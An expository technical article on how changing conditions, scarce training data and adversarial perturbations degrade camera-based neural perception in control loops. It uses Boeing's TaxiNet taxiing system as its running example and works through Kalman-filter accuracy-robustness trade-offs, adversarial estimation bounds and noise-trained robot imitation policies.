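# How changing conditions, limited training data and deliberate manipulation degrade learned camera perception used for control

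## How a camera image becomes a steering command

Perception-based control means steering a machine using a learned model's estimates from sensor data, usually camera images. Cameras detect road markings and runway paint that simpler sensors miss. In a car, drone or aircraft, the camera takes a picture, a neural network estimates the machine's position from it, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to example images. It is the weak point because engineers have trained it on a finite set of images and measured its accuracy only on similar ones. The conditions in those images are called nominal conditions, and any difference between the training images and those the machine encounters in operation is called a distribution shift.

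Misreading a camera image matters more when a machine steers by the result. The estimate from each image determines how the machine moves, and that movement determines where the camera takes the next image. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. An error therefore changes which images arrive later, and may bring the machine to places that don't appear in the training set.

### One turn of the loop

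TaxiNet, the running example from here on, is an experimental system that Boeing built to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes pictures, a network estimates two numbers from each picture, and a handwritten controller turns those numbers into a steering angle. The paper does not give the controller's coefficients. Those in common use come from a smaller public benchmark by researchers at Stanford, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes as based on Boeing's system. Both versions run in the flight simulator X-Plane.

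The loop begins when the camera's lens projects the scene, including the asphalt, painted centreline and edge lines, onto a sensor that converts the light into pixel values. The image depends on where the aircraft is and on conditions such as light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) represents the camera as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the state (here the aircraft's position and heading) and ξ is everything else that alters the image.

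The Stanford version processes each picture before the network receives it. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to grey, divide it into 128 boxes and average the 16 brightest pixels in each box. This reduces a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels to a grid of 8 by 16. They then shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift cancels a uniform brightening or dimming, but not a shadow, which darkens only part of the grid.

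A very small network, with 32 neurons in three hidden layers, takes this grid as input and estimates the cross-track error p (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway). This network is the perception map, the learned function that turns a camera image into a measurement of part of the state. The perception error is the difference between the network's estimate and the true value.

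Next comes the controller. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering law as

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ,

where φ is the steering angle and the network's estimates take the place of the true p and θ. An aircraft to one side of the line steers back towards it, and the heading term eases the steering off as the nose comes round.

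Katz and colleagues print the law without units, but p must be in metres and θ and φ in degrees. Akinwande and colleagues list the heading in radians. If both angles were in radians, a 5-metre offset would produce a steering angle of 3.7 radians, which is more than half a full turn. A linearised calculation with one steering update per second then gives an oscillation that grows by about half every second. With both angles in degrees, the same offset produces a steering angle of 3.7 degrees, and the error shrinks by roughly a quarter per second. *SAVER* (2024) also uses degrees for the heading when it applies the same law to an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the line with a heading of 10 degrees. The safety proof by Katz and colleagues also supports degrees, because it needs tan φ to increase over the whole range of states, out to 11 metres and 30 degrees. In degrees, the largest command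 in that range is about 21, so the condition holds. In radians, the largest command exceeds 8, and the condition fails because tan φ is undefined at several points within the range.

The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels. Its cross-track error therefore changes by 5 sin θ metres per second, where θ is its heading, and its heading changes by tan φ radians per second, where φ is the steering angle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) updates the aircraft's position and heading every 0.05 seconds but its steering only once a second, so the aircraft travels 5 metres on a steering command computed from a single image.

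At the start taken from *SAVER*, the aircraft is 5 metres from the line and its nose points 10 degrees away from it. If the network estimates both numbers correctly, the command is −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10, or −8.1 degrees. One second later, the heading error has fallen to just under 2 degrees, but the aircraft has drifted another half metre outwards. The camera takes its next picture from there, and the new command is about −4.9 degrees. If the network had estimated the starting distance as 4 metres, the first command would have been 0.74 degrees weaker. That difference is small for one second, but whether it stays small depends on whether the network makes the same mistake on the next picture.

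Boeing requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. For tests that start up to 8 metres away, Fremont and colleagues relax this requirement: the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres inside ten seconds and then stay there. The Stanford benchmark requires only that the aircraft stay on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre. "Safe" can mean either standard in the literature on TaxiNet, so an aircraft that wanders 6 metres off the line can be called safe despite far exceeding the 1.5-metre limit. The stricter test also leaves little margin. With perfect estimates, the Stanford steering law brings an aircraft that starts 8 metres out and parallel to the runway to about 1.4 metres from the centreline after ten seconds.

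### The camera as a noisy sensor

Control engineers usually write the loop as a pair of linear equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the state, u the command, and w the disturbance that the model of motion leaves out, such as a gust or a bump. The matrix A describes how the state develops on its own and B what the command does to it. The measurement is y, C picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures, and v is the measurement error. For TaxiNet, with steps of one second and small angles, the first equation becomes

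p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.087 θ(t) + 0.044 φ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + φ(t)

plus disturbances. The network reports both p and θ, so C is simply the identity matrix.

These equations don't include an image, although the image is a complicated, nonlinear function of position and the network that reads it is another. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) justifies this by treating the camera and the perception map together as one sensor. The camera turns the state into an image, and the perception map turns the image back into an estimate of part of the state. Together they take in a position and output a position with some error, as a cheap range-finder would. The controller needs only that reading and some description of how wrong it tends to be.

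This model is always true, because any output equals the right answer plus some remainder. The assumptions that matter are about the remainder, v(t). The textbook version assumes it is random, zero on average, independent from one moment to the next, and bell-shaped, with a size described by the noise covariance R. Perception errors have no reason to behave like that. The same stretch of runway in the same light tends to produce the same mistake, so errors a second apart can be very similar. Dean and colleagues reject the bell curve for perception errors and instead assume an upper limit on their size. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, assume a bell curve in their proofs, but report numerical examples in which their main result seems to hold without it.

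### Weighing the picture against the prediction

Many systems put a filter between the perception map and the controller. The filter keeps a running best guess of position, speed and heading, the state estimate, and corrects it whenever a measurement comes in. Al Makdah and colleagues write it as

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + K [ y(t+1) − C A x̂(t) ],

where x̂ is the estimate. (They leave out the command u; a filter on a steered vehicle adds its known effect to the prediction.) The term A x̂(t) is where the machine should be by now, according to the model of motion. The bracket holds the innovation, the difference between the new measurement and the value that the filter predicted for it. The estimator gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. With K at zero the filter ignores the camera, and with a gain of one it takes the camera's word for everything.

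The Kalman filter is the version of this formula with the smallest mean squared error, provided that the noise statistics are right. For a single quantity, its gain is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and R is that of the measurement error. Suppose the motion model predicts that the aircraft is 1.0 metre from the centreline, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the network's reading of the camera image is 2.0 metres. If the engineers assume a standard deviation of 0.25 metres for the camera's errors, K is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8 and the estimate is 1.8 metres. If they assume 1 metre, K is 0.2 and the same reading gives an estimate of 1.2 metres.

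The weight therefore depends on how large the camera's errors are assumed to be. Engineers estimate this from the training data by running the network on images with known positions and measuring the spread of its errors. A fixed-gain filter does not update this assumption, so if the errors grow in operation, it keeps moving its estimate by the same fraction of each innovation. A smaller gain gives some protection but reduces accuracy in nominal conditions, a trade-off that Al Makdah and colleagues prove for linear filters.

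The published TaxiNet designs skip this stage and feed the network's estimates directly into the steering law. This is equivalent to a gain of one, so every perception error reaches the steering law without being reduced.

### How the learned error statistics go wrong

Al Makdah and colleagues name three causes of degraded perception. The first is limited training data. TaxiNet steered an aircraft off the runway where a second runway crosses it, and did better there after Fremont and colleagues retrained it with more pictures from around the crossing. The second is a sudden change in the environment, such as rain in the driving simulator CARLA, where the errors of a perception map trained in clear weather follow a different distribution. The third is manipulation, as in *GUARDIAN* (2026), where deliberately computed changes to the observations can push a simulated taxiing aircraft outside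 its safety limits.

The model represents changing conditions, limited training data and deliberate manipulation all as an incorrect R. This keeps the mathematics manageable but ignores a real difference between them. R describes random scatter, so no value of R can represent a bias, such as a shadow that moves every reading half a metre to the left. It also doesn't describe an attacker, who does not choose the next image at random.

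*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) separates covariate shift, where the scene's content is the same but its image looks different, from changes in the content itself. Fog, dusk and a faulty sensor cause covariate shift. Changes in content are either semantic shifts or novelties. In a semantic shift, objects from familiar categories look or behave unusually, like an overturned truck. A novelty belongs to no category the model has, as in the paper's example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network with no dog category.

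Noise removal or a backup sensor can help when the imaging has changed, but Ferreira and colleagues argue that neither deals with a semantic shift. If a runway crossing hides the centreline, for example, a sharper image still won't show it.

TaxiNet fits these categories only roughly, because it outputs distances and angles and has no list of objects to recognize. Dim morning light is a change of imaging, and the runway crossing is a change of content. The aircraft's own shadow, which enters the frame on clear afternoons, partly fits both categories, because lighting causes it but it adds a new dark shape to the asphalt. Manipulation can cause either kind of change, by altering pixel values or by adding something physical to the scene, such as black lines on a road that a network wrongly detects as lane markings. However, Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar images are harmless,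 while some images well within the training distribution still produce wrong answers.

### Designs without a separate estimate

TaxiNet is modular. Its perception stage outputs two numbers with physical meaning, and a controller computes commands from them. An end-to-end policy instead maps pixels to commands in one learned step. Vision-language-action models are large-scale end-to-end policies for robots. They map camera images and an instruction in words, such as a request to put a cup on a shelf, to robot actions.

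The line between the two designs is not always sharp. The last layer of Julian and colleagues' network is linear, and so is their earlier control law, which commands the rudder. They therefore merge the two into a single network that takes in pixels and outputs a rudder command. From outside, it looks like an end-to-end policy, but it is still modular because anyone can undo the merger, recover the estimates of p and θ, and compare them with the aircraft's true position.

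That comparison helps locate the cause of a failure. To find which part of TaxiNet caused its failures, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true values and reran the failed cases. All of them then met the relaxed requirement, so the network was at fault. An end-to-end policy that exposes no estimate doesn't allow this test. It also has no perception error in the sense above, so there is no R to set incorrectly and no innovation to monitor.

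A drawback of modularity is that somebody must decide in advance which few numbers the controller needs and supply a model of how the machine moves. This is easy for a taxiing aircraft but may be impossible for a robot that handles unfamiliar kitchenware. Dean and colleagues favour the modular approach, but they acknowledge that the need for such detailed specification had limited classical control with complex sensors, while end-to-end learning had already managed sophisticated tasks.

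End-to-end systems face the same dusk, fog and tampering, but the evidence about them comes from how well they drive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), for instance, adds heavy noise to the camera images of five driving models and measures how much of the route the car completes, what infractions it commits and whether it collides. A collision in such a test could mean that the model misread the road, or that it read the road correctly and chose a bad action.

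## What a filter loses when the camera's noise differs from what was learned

Al Makdah and colleagues proved that, among the best linear filters with a fixed gain, those with lower error under the learned noise statistics are more sensitive to changes in those statistics.

### Error and sensitivity

Let e be the true state minus the estimate. From one step to the next it follows

e(t+1) = A_K e(t) + B_K w(t) − K v(t+1),

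where A_K = A − KCA and B_K = I − KC. Part of the old error survives, part of the new disturbance w joins it, and the camera's error v enters through the gain. For a single measured quantity, raising K from zero towards one shrinks the first two terms and enlarges the third.

If w and v are random with covariances Q and R, the covariance of e settles at a matrix P_K that solves

P_K = A_K P_K A_Kᵀ + B_K Q B_Kᵀ + K R Kᵀ.

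This is a Lyapunov equation, in which the error that survives each step plus the error that enters equals the error that was there before. The trace of P_K (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the mean squared error of the whole estimate after the camera's correction, written P(K). The Kalman gain is the K that minimizes P(K).

The sensitivity S(K) is the rate at which P(K) grows with the noise covariance, or formally the trace of the derivative of P(K) with respect to R. Al Makdah and colleagues show that it is also the trace of a matrix S_K that solves a similar equation:

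S_K = A_K S_K A_Kᵀ + K Kᵀ.

For a fixed gain, the error changes linearly with R, because R appears only once in the equation for P_K, to the first power. If the noise variance rises by d in every measured direction, the error rises by exactly d × S(K), however large d is. The paper presents its bound on the damage as an approximation for small changes, but that restriction is unnecessary when the gain is fixed.

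### A worked example with one quantity

Take a single quantity that shrinks by a tenth at each step (a = 0.9), receives random disturbances of variance 1, and appears directly in the camera's measurement with an error variance R that engineers have learned to be 1. The two equations then reduce to

P = [(1 − K)² + K² R] / [1 − 0.81 (1 − K)²]

S = K² / [1 − 0.81 (1 − K)²].

The Kalman gain for R = 1 is 0.597. The table compares it with three smaller gains, in nominal conditions and after the noise variance rises to 5.

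| Gain K | Error at R = 1 | Sensitivity S | Error at R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.597 (Kalman) | 0.597 | 0.411 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.313 | 1.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.962 | 0.149 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 |

As the noise variance increases, the filter with a gain of 0.3 goes from 61% worse than the Kalman filter to 30% better. The two perform equally well at a variance of about 2.4, so the Kalman gain is the better choice for an engineer who expects the variance to stay below that. The standard deviation of the camera's error has to grow by a little over half before the lower gain gives better results.

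Lowering K from the Kalman gain of 0.597 to 0.5 reduces nominal accuracy by 5% and sensitivity by 24%. The error is at its minimum at the Kalman gain, so small changes in K barely affect it, while the sensitivity is still rising with K there. As K is lowered further, each reduction loses more accuracy than the last.

The filter in the last row has zero gain, so changes in the camera's noise cannot affect it, yet its error is the largest in the table even at R = 5. Calling a filter "robust" can therefore mislead, because low sensitivity means only that its error changes little. If the camera's noise fell below the learned level, the less sensitive filter with a gain of 0.3 would also benefit less than the Kalman filter.

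Al Makdah and colleagues point out that, besides the larger error, wrong noise statistics give wrong confidence bounds, which may lead a controller to make a harmful decision. In the example, engineers who still assume R = 1 calculate an error variance of 0.597 when the real one is 2.24. If the errors are bell-shaped, their 95% interval contains the true value only about 69% of the time.

### Choosing the gain

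To find the best possible exchange between the two quantities, Al Makdah and colleagues fix a limit δ on the nominal error and look for the least sensitive filter within it:

minimise S(K) subject to P(K) ≤ δ.

The problem is not convex, so in principle a search could get stuck at a poor local solution. They prove that there is only one local minimum, and that it has the form

K*(λ) = X Cᵀ (C X Cᵀ + I + λR)⁻¹,

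where the matrix X solves

X = A X Aᵀ − A X Cᵀ (C X Cᵀ + I + λR)⁻¹ C X Aᵀ + λQ.

The gain K*(λ) minimises S(K) + λP(K), so a larger λ gives more weight to accuracy relative to robustness. The gain is zero at λ = 0 and approaches the Kalman gain as λ grows without limit. Each δ between those extremes has exactly one λ, which a computer can find by bisection.

Dividing the equation for X by λ gives the ordinary Kalman equation with R + I/λ in place of R. The most robust filter for a given accuracy is therefore a Kalman filter designed with the same extra variance, 1/λ, added to every measurement. The gain of 0.3 in the worked example is the Kalman gain for a noise variance of 5.4, which is why it does so well when the actual variance is 5. The best fixed gain for that variance, 0.311, gives practically the same error.

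An engineer can also use this to choose λ. If the variance in each measured direction can rise by at most d, a filter's worst-case error is P(K) + d × S(K), and setting λ = 1/d minimizes it. Al Makdah and colleagues instead limit the total increase over all the measurements, so with several measurements their formula is an upper bound and may overstate the worst case.

The trade-off is strict because, at each optimal gain, the slope of S with respect to K equals −λ times the slope of P. Since λ is positive, the two slopes point in opposite directions, so any small change in K that lowers one quantity raises the other. However, the theorem covers only fixed gains. The proof does not rule out a filter that re-estimates R while running and moves along the curve as conditions change.

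### A simulated vehicle and the CARLA rain data

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the result on a simulated vehicle that follows a set path in a plane. The vehicle's state was its position and velocity along two axes, and the camera measured only position. The learned noise covariance was 0.1 I, but the covariance in the harder test was 2.5 I, which made the typical measurement error five times larger. One controller used the Kalman filter and the other used a robust filter with λ = 0.307.

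In nominal conditions, the vehicle with the Kalman filter followed the path more closely than the one with the robust filter. When the researchers gradually increased the noise, the Kalman filter still performed better after small increases, but the robust filter performed better after large ones.

The paper plots these tracking errors without printing the values, but the estimation errors behind them can be calculated from the published matrices. Summed over both axes, and over position and velocity, the Kalman filter's mean squared error rises from 0.55 to 5.1, and the robust filter's from 1.25 to 3.1. The two filters have equal error at a noise variance of about 0.73, seven times the learned value. The chosen λ is equivalent to designing the robust filter for a variance of 0.1 + 1/0.307, or about 3.4, which is somewhat higher than the variance in the harder test. The robust filter has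 the lower error in that test partly because its designers guessed the size of the change well.

The test with the rain data from CARLA is closer to a real camera. The researchers designed six filters with different limits on the nominal error and ran them with errors drawn from the clear-weather and rain distributions, neither of which had to be bell-shaped. They defined a filter's approximate sensitivity as the increase in its error from clear weather to rain, divided by its error in clear weather. The most accurate filter was the most sensitive, and the least accurate was the least sensitive.

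This measure exaggerates the pattern because it divides by the nominal error. If two filters deteriorate by the same absolute amount, the less accurate one scores as less sensitive. In the worked example, raising R from 1 to 5 adds 2.75 times as much error to the Kalman filter as to the filter with a gain of 0.3, but the ratio is 4.4 on the relative measure. The direction of the result still holds, though the published curve may be too steep.

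In a further simulation, the researchers examined the trade-off using driving performance, measured by the sum of squared deviations and squared commands, instead of estimation error. Better performance again came with greater sensitivity. The trade-off curve was the same whether they adjusted the filter's gain, the steering gain, or both. When they kept the standard optimal steering gain, the best filter was the one from the theorem. They did not prove these results, but the matching curves suggest that designers can also make the system more robust by steering less sharply on the same estimate.

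### Where the assumptions give way

The equations for P_K and S_K use only variances, so they hold for any independent errors with an average of zero, even if the errors are not bell-shaped. The assumption of bell-shaped noise is needed for a different claim, that no nonlinear filter could beat the Kalman filter. The algebra therefore gives reason to expect a trade-off among linear filters in the CARLA data.

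The assumptions that errors are independent and average zero are harder to justify for a camera. In the worked example, 94% of a constant bias remains in the estimate with the Kalman gain and 81% with the gain of 0.3. Halving the gain removes nearly two thirds of the sensitivity to random noise but little of the bias. The CARLA test may also have missed such a bias, since a covariance usually measures scatter around the average error, not the average itself.

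The main proof also requires a stable system, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself. Al Makdah and colleagues extend it to unstable systems but leave open the case where A has eigenvalues of size exactly one, meaning that a disturbance neither fades nor grows by itself. For example, a car pushed half a metre to the left stays there until somebody steers it back. Their simulated vehicle and the linearised equations for TaxiNet both fall into this unresolved case.

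For such systems, the curve differs at its far end, where the gain K approaches zero. With a = 1 in the scalar formulas, the sensitivity K / (2 − K) still falls towards zero with the gain, but the error from disturbances grows without limit. An engineer can't switch to a filter that ignores the camera, because without measurements the position estimate drifts away from the true position.

The theory also assumes that R does not depend on the vehicle's position. In closed-loop operation, however, the filter's errors can lead the vehicle to unfamiliar places and so increase the noise. How far this can go depends on how well the training images cover the route. The CARLA test could not show this effect either, because it used the linear model as the vehicle, and the images did not depend on where the vehicle had gone.

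### When an attacker chooses the error

S(K) describes the average effect of noisier measurements. An attacker who alters the images would look for the most damaging error, and may know what values the ordinary noise has taken so far. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, analysed a filter facing such an attacker.

They write the estimate as LY, where Y is the stack of all measurements so far and L the matrix of weights that the filter gives them. The attacker adds a disturbance to Y whose total length, counted over all the measurements, is at most ε, and picks the one that makes the squared error largest. Averaging this worst case over the ordinary random noise gives the adversarial error. Its gap from the ordinary error lies between

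2ε E‖Lᵀ(x − LY)‖ + ε² μ_min and 2ε E‖Lᵀ(x − LY)‖ + ε² μ_max,

where E means the average and μ_min and μ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The bounds differ only in the ε² term, so for a weak attacker they nearly coincide. For a single estimated quantity, the upper bound is exact.

The same sensitivity turns up here. If a fixed-gain filter has run for a long time, the sum of its squared weights on past measurements equals S(K). Heavy weights let random noise through, and they give an attacker leverage for the same reason. In the worked example the adversarial error comes to

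P + 2ε √S E|e| + ε² S.

With ε = 1, which equals shifting one reading by one standard deviation of the ordinary noise, the Kalman filter's error rises from 0.597 to 1.80 at the moment the attacker targets. Random noise would do the same damage only with a variance of about 3.9, almost four times the learned value. The error of the more cautious filter, which has a gain of 0.3, rises from 0.962 to 1.72, so it is already slightly better at this small budget. At ε = 2, the error is 3.8 for the Kalman filter and 2.8 for the cautious one.

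Al Makdah and colleagues prove that a trade-off exists but not how severe it is for a given machine. Zhang and colleagues relate the severity to observability, which is how strongly the state shows up in the measurements. They measure it with the observability gramian,

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …,

with one term for each measurement. If an eigenvalue of W is small, the machine can be in quite different states and still produce almost the same readings. A filter must then magnify small differences between readings to tell those states apart, and it magnifies the attacker's contribution along with them. Their lower bound on the damage to a Kalman filter grows as W becomes small overall, and their upper bound shrinks as the smallest eigenvalue of W increases.

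TaxiNet avoids this problem because its network outputs the heading directly. If it output only the cross-track error, a filter would have to estimate the heading from sideways drift, and one degree of heading produces a drift of 8.7 centimetres per second. Camera errors of 25 centimetres would hide this drift, and a small false movement of the centreline would look like a heading change of several degrees.

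Simulations agree with the bounds. In one, the state rotates in a plane and the sensor measures only one of its two coordinates. As Zhang and colleagues slowed the rotation, the other coordinate took longer to affect the readings, the smallest eigenvalue of W fell from 1.22 to 0.58, and the trade-off became more severe. A small neural network in place of the linear filter gave roughly the same trade-off in a similar test. The network result is weaker evidence because the search for the worst attack was approximate and may have missed more damaging ones.

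They also added a drift to the sensor that rose and fell once every ten steps. The filter designed to withstand an attacker had a much lower error than the Kalman filter, even though the drift was not chosen to do harm. Without the drift, the Kalman filter was the most accurate. H∞ filters, the classical design for the worst case alone, were overly conservative in both settings.

One theoretical result is that when some part of the state is hard to observe, more ordinary sensor noise can lower the upper bound on the attacker's damage, because a filter designed for noisy measurements gives them less weight. Adding 1/λ to R reduces their weight in the same way.

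### What the robust design costs on an ordinary day

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated how much performance a robust design loses when no attacker is present. They also extended the analysis to the controller. They measured performance as the long-run average of squared deviations and squared commands. The parameter γ describes the attacker assumed in the design, and a larger γ means a weaker attacker.

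When the controller receives the exact state, the extra cost has an upper and a lower bound. If the assumed attacker is weak, both bounds are roughly proportional to 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ divides them by about sixteen. They also depend on controllability, which is how strongly commands can move the state. The upper bound grows when some direction of the state responds weakly to commands, and the lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the machine under its normal controller. For state estimation, the bounds depend on observability instead.

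The bounds show the trend in performance lost to robustness better than they show the amount. In a scalar test with a = 0.9 and γ = 4, Lee and colleagues reduced c, which sets how strongly the state appears in the measurement. The actual loss rose, and the lower bound followed it closely. The upper bound also rose but was several orders of magnitude too high, so an engineer could not use it to plan for the loss.

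Poor controllability and poor observability compound each other's effects. The researchers showed this with a simulated object whose position changes by ρ times its velocity at each step. When ρ is small, commands take a long time to affect the position, and position readings contain little information about the velocity. As ρ shrank, the trade-off widened in control with exact measurements and in estimation alone, but it widened most when a controller had to work from noisy measurements.

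In Lee and colleagues' camera example, a pole is balanced on a cart and the camera tracks one point on the pole. The lower that point is, the less its movement reveals about the pole's angle, and lowering it made the trade-off more severe. They then ran linear controllers on the full nonlinear model with the point at 95%, 90% and 85% of the pole's length. Although only slight random noise acted on the cart, the robust controller performed significantly better than the one designed for random noise alone, and its advantage grew as the point was lowered. The robust controller's allowance for an attacker also covered the mismatch between the pole's motion and the approximate equations used for the design. The result is encouraging for using linear theory on nonlinear machines, but it comes from one simulated device.

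### Robots trained on noisy positions

A learned policy has no explicit gain, but training it on noisy readings gives it something similar. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this effect in simulated robot arms that learned from 200 human demonstrations per task. In one task, Square, the arm places a nut, and in the other, Can, it picks up and moves a can. He trained a plain feed-forward network and a diffusion policy, which generates a series of movements by refining random numbers step by step.

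The demonstrators could see the object, so their arm movements lead towards it. The arm's own position therefore contains a clue to where the object is, which Malili calls a proprioceptive anchor. A policy can combine this clue with the noisy reading of the object's position. He found that it gives the reading a weight of

α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the noise in training and V the variance of the error in the anchor. This has the form of the scalar Kalman gain, with the anchor in the place of the prediction from the motion model. Malili estimates α by shifting the reading slightly and comparing the policy's response with that of a policy trained on clean readings.

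V turned out to be a property of the trained policy, and it was much smaller than estimates from the demonstrations. Standard statistical models of the Square data put the anchor's typical error at about 30 millimetres, which predicts α = 0.86 for 12 millimetres of training noise. Malili registered this prediction in advance, but the diffusion policies had an α of 0.23, as if the anchor's typical error were 6.5 millimetres. He then measured V at 12 millimetres and used it to predict α at other noise levels. All ten predictions fell within the tolerances he had set beforehand, with an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard method.

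The amount of training data also affected α, the weight given to the camera's reading. Feed-forward networks trained with 12 millimetres of noise had an α of 0.60 after 200 demonstrations and 0.36 after 50. With few examples, a network can learn a closer link between arm and object than exists outside the training set, and it then gives the camera's reading too little weight.

A low α protected the robot from a wrong reading less than expected. Malili let the policies control the arm while the reading was off by a constant 10 millimetres, and the arm's aim moved by more than α times the offset in all 15 policies that met the test's entry conditions. During training, a person who saw the object had set the arm's position. In the test, the policy set it while steering towards the wrong place, so the anchor moved with the error. Malili had predicted that every policy would follow the offset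 completely, but 8 did and 7 followed it partly, so he recorded the result as mixed.

Some of the feed-forward networks only partly followed the false readings. A later check suggests that they responded weakly to the object in general and had no special protection against false readings, since they responded about as weakly when the real object moved. The check did not cover the diffusion policies, some of which may have kept a little protection.

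Diffusion policies with a lower α failed more often, even when the readings were perfect. Those trained on clean data completed the Can task every time, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise succeeded in 88%, 65% and 22% of attempts. Malili then used α to predict how often new policies trained with 9 and 18 millimetres of noise would succeed, before running them. He predicted 76% and 40% and observed 76% and 38%. The training noise alone predicts these results equally well, so they don't establish that the low weight on the reading caused the failures.

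The theorem for linear filters shows that accuracy can be traded for lower sensitivity. Diffusion policies trained with noise lost accuracy without becoming less sensitive. When Malili added 12 millimetres of noise to the readings during operation, none of the noise-trained groups beat the clean-trained policies on average, and on the Can task they did worse by 12 to 72 percentage points. Feed-forward networks trained with noise did improve on the Square task, by 17 to 30 points. Noise training may have failed to help the diffusion policies partly because the clean-trained ones already average out fast noise by carrying out eight movements before taking in a new reading.

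Malili trained only two copies of each of these policies. All of them received the object's position as numbers with artificial bell-shaped noise added, whereas a real camera's errors vary with viewpoint and with whatever blocks the view. He leaves open whether policies that work directly from images follow the same law.

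## How bias, random noise, delay and missing images pass through the loop

A camera reading can be wrong in the same direction for minutes, wrong by a different random amount in each image, out of date, or missing. These faults affect the motion differently, and TaxiNet is simple enough that the differences can be calculated. Unless stated otherwise, the TaxiNet figures below come from its linearised equations, with one image and one steering update per second and no filter.

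### Bias

Suppose that the network's cross-track reading is always off by b_p metres and its heading reading by b_θ degrees. The aircraft stops drifting sideways only when its nose is parallel to the runway, and it stops turning only when the steering angle is zero. With both conditions in the steering law that Katz and colleagues give,

0 = −0.74 (p + b_p) − 0.44 b_θ,

which gives

p = −b_p − 0.595 b_θ.

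The aircraft therefore settles off the line by a distance equal to the cross-track bias, on the opposite side. Each degree of heading bias adds 0.6 metres. A heading bias of 2.5 degrees alone is enough to reach Boeing's 1.5-metre limit, as is a cross-track bias of 0.9 metres combined with a heading bias of 1 degree in the same direction.

Increasing both coefficients by the same factor doesn't reduce the steady offset, because the offset depends only on their ratio. Engineers usually remove a steady offset with integral action, which keeps adding steering for as long as the measured offset lasts. Here it would remove the part caused by heading bias but leave the part caused by cross-track bias, because it brings the network's reading to zero and not the aircraft's true position.

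A filter doesn't help much either. For a single quantity that multiplies by a at each step, a constant bias b in the measurement shifts the estimate by

b × K / [1 − a(1 − K)].

This explains the 94% and 81% in the earlier example, where a = 0.9. With a = 1, the whole bias reaches the estimate at any gain above zero. An unstable system amplifies the bias. With a = 1.2 and a gain of 0.5, for example, the estimate is off by 1.25 b.

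A filter that uses only TaxiNet's readings and the steering commands cannot detect a cross-track bias. The equations of motion are the same wherever the aircraft is across the runway, so an aircraft on the centreline with a half-metre bias produces the same readings as one half a metre off the centreline with no bias. Heading bias is easier to detect because the biased readings imply a sideways drift that the cross-track readings don't show.

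The bias takes time to move the aircraft. The table gives the largest displacement when the aircraft starts on the line and the cross-track reading is wrong by 1 metre for a limited time.

| How long the 1-metre error lasts | Largest displacement of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1 image | 0.11 m |
| 2 images | 0.22 m |
| 5 images | 0.52 m |
| 10 images | 0.84 m |
| Permanently | 1.00 m |

A single bad image does almost no harm, even when its error is large. Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with a tyre mark drawn on the runway, but dropped the mark because its effect was negligible. That fits the calculation, since an aircraft soon rolls past a mark, although the network may have ignored it. The aircraft's shadow moves with the aircraft, so any error it causes can last for the whole run.

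### Random noise

If the cross-track error is random and independent from one image to the next, it largely averages out, because each error starts a small swerve that later errors are as likely to cancel as to increase. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre makes the aircraft's position vary with a standard deviation of only 0.28 metres. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.7 metres to put the aircraft outside the 1.5-metre limit 5% of the time.

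This protection depends on the errors being independent. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the aircraft's standard deviation rises to 0.47 metres for the same 1 metre of noise. At a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 0.82 metres, and the noise is almost as harmful as a bias. A test that measures only the average size of a network's errors can't distinguish these cases.

A filter averages noise too, and as the scalar example showed, lowering its gain does far more against noise than against bias.

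Noise in the pixels differs from noise in the readings because it can produce errors that don't average zero even when the noise itself does. This wouldn't happen if the network were a linear function of the pixels, but most of TaxiNet's neurons pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. A neuron whose input would be exactly zero without noise therefore outputs, on average, 0.4 times the standard deviation of any bell-shaped noise added to that input. Later layers combine many such shifts, which may not cancel.

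Julian and colleagues average only the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels in each box before the network receives the image, which can have a similar effect. In a box of plain asphalt, normally distributed noise raises that average by nearly two standard deviations, because the brightest pixels are mostly those the noise has brightened. In a box with just 16 pixels of bright paint, those pixels are selected with or without noise, so the average barely changes. The painted line therefore stands out less from the asphalt, and shifting the whole grid to a mean of 0.5 doesn't restore the contrast.

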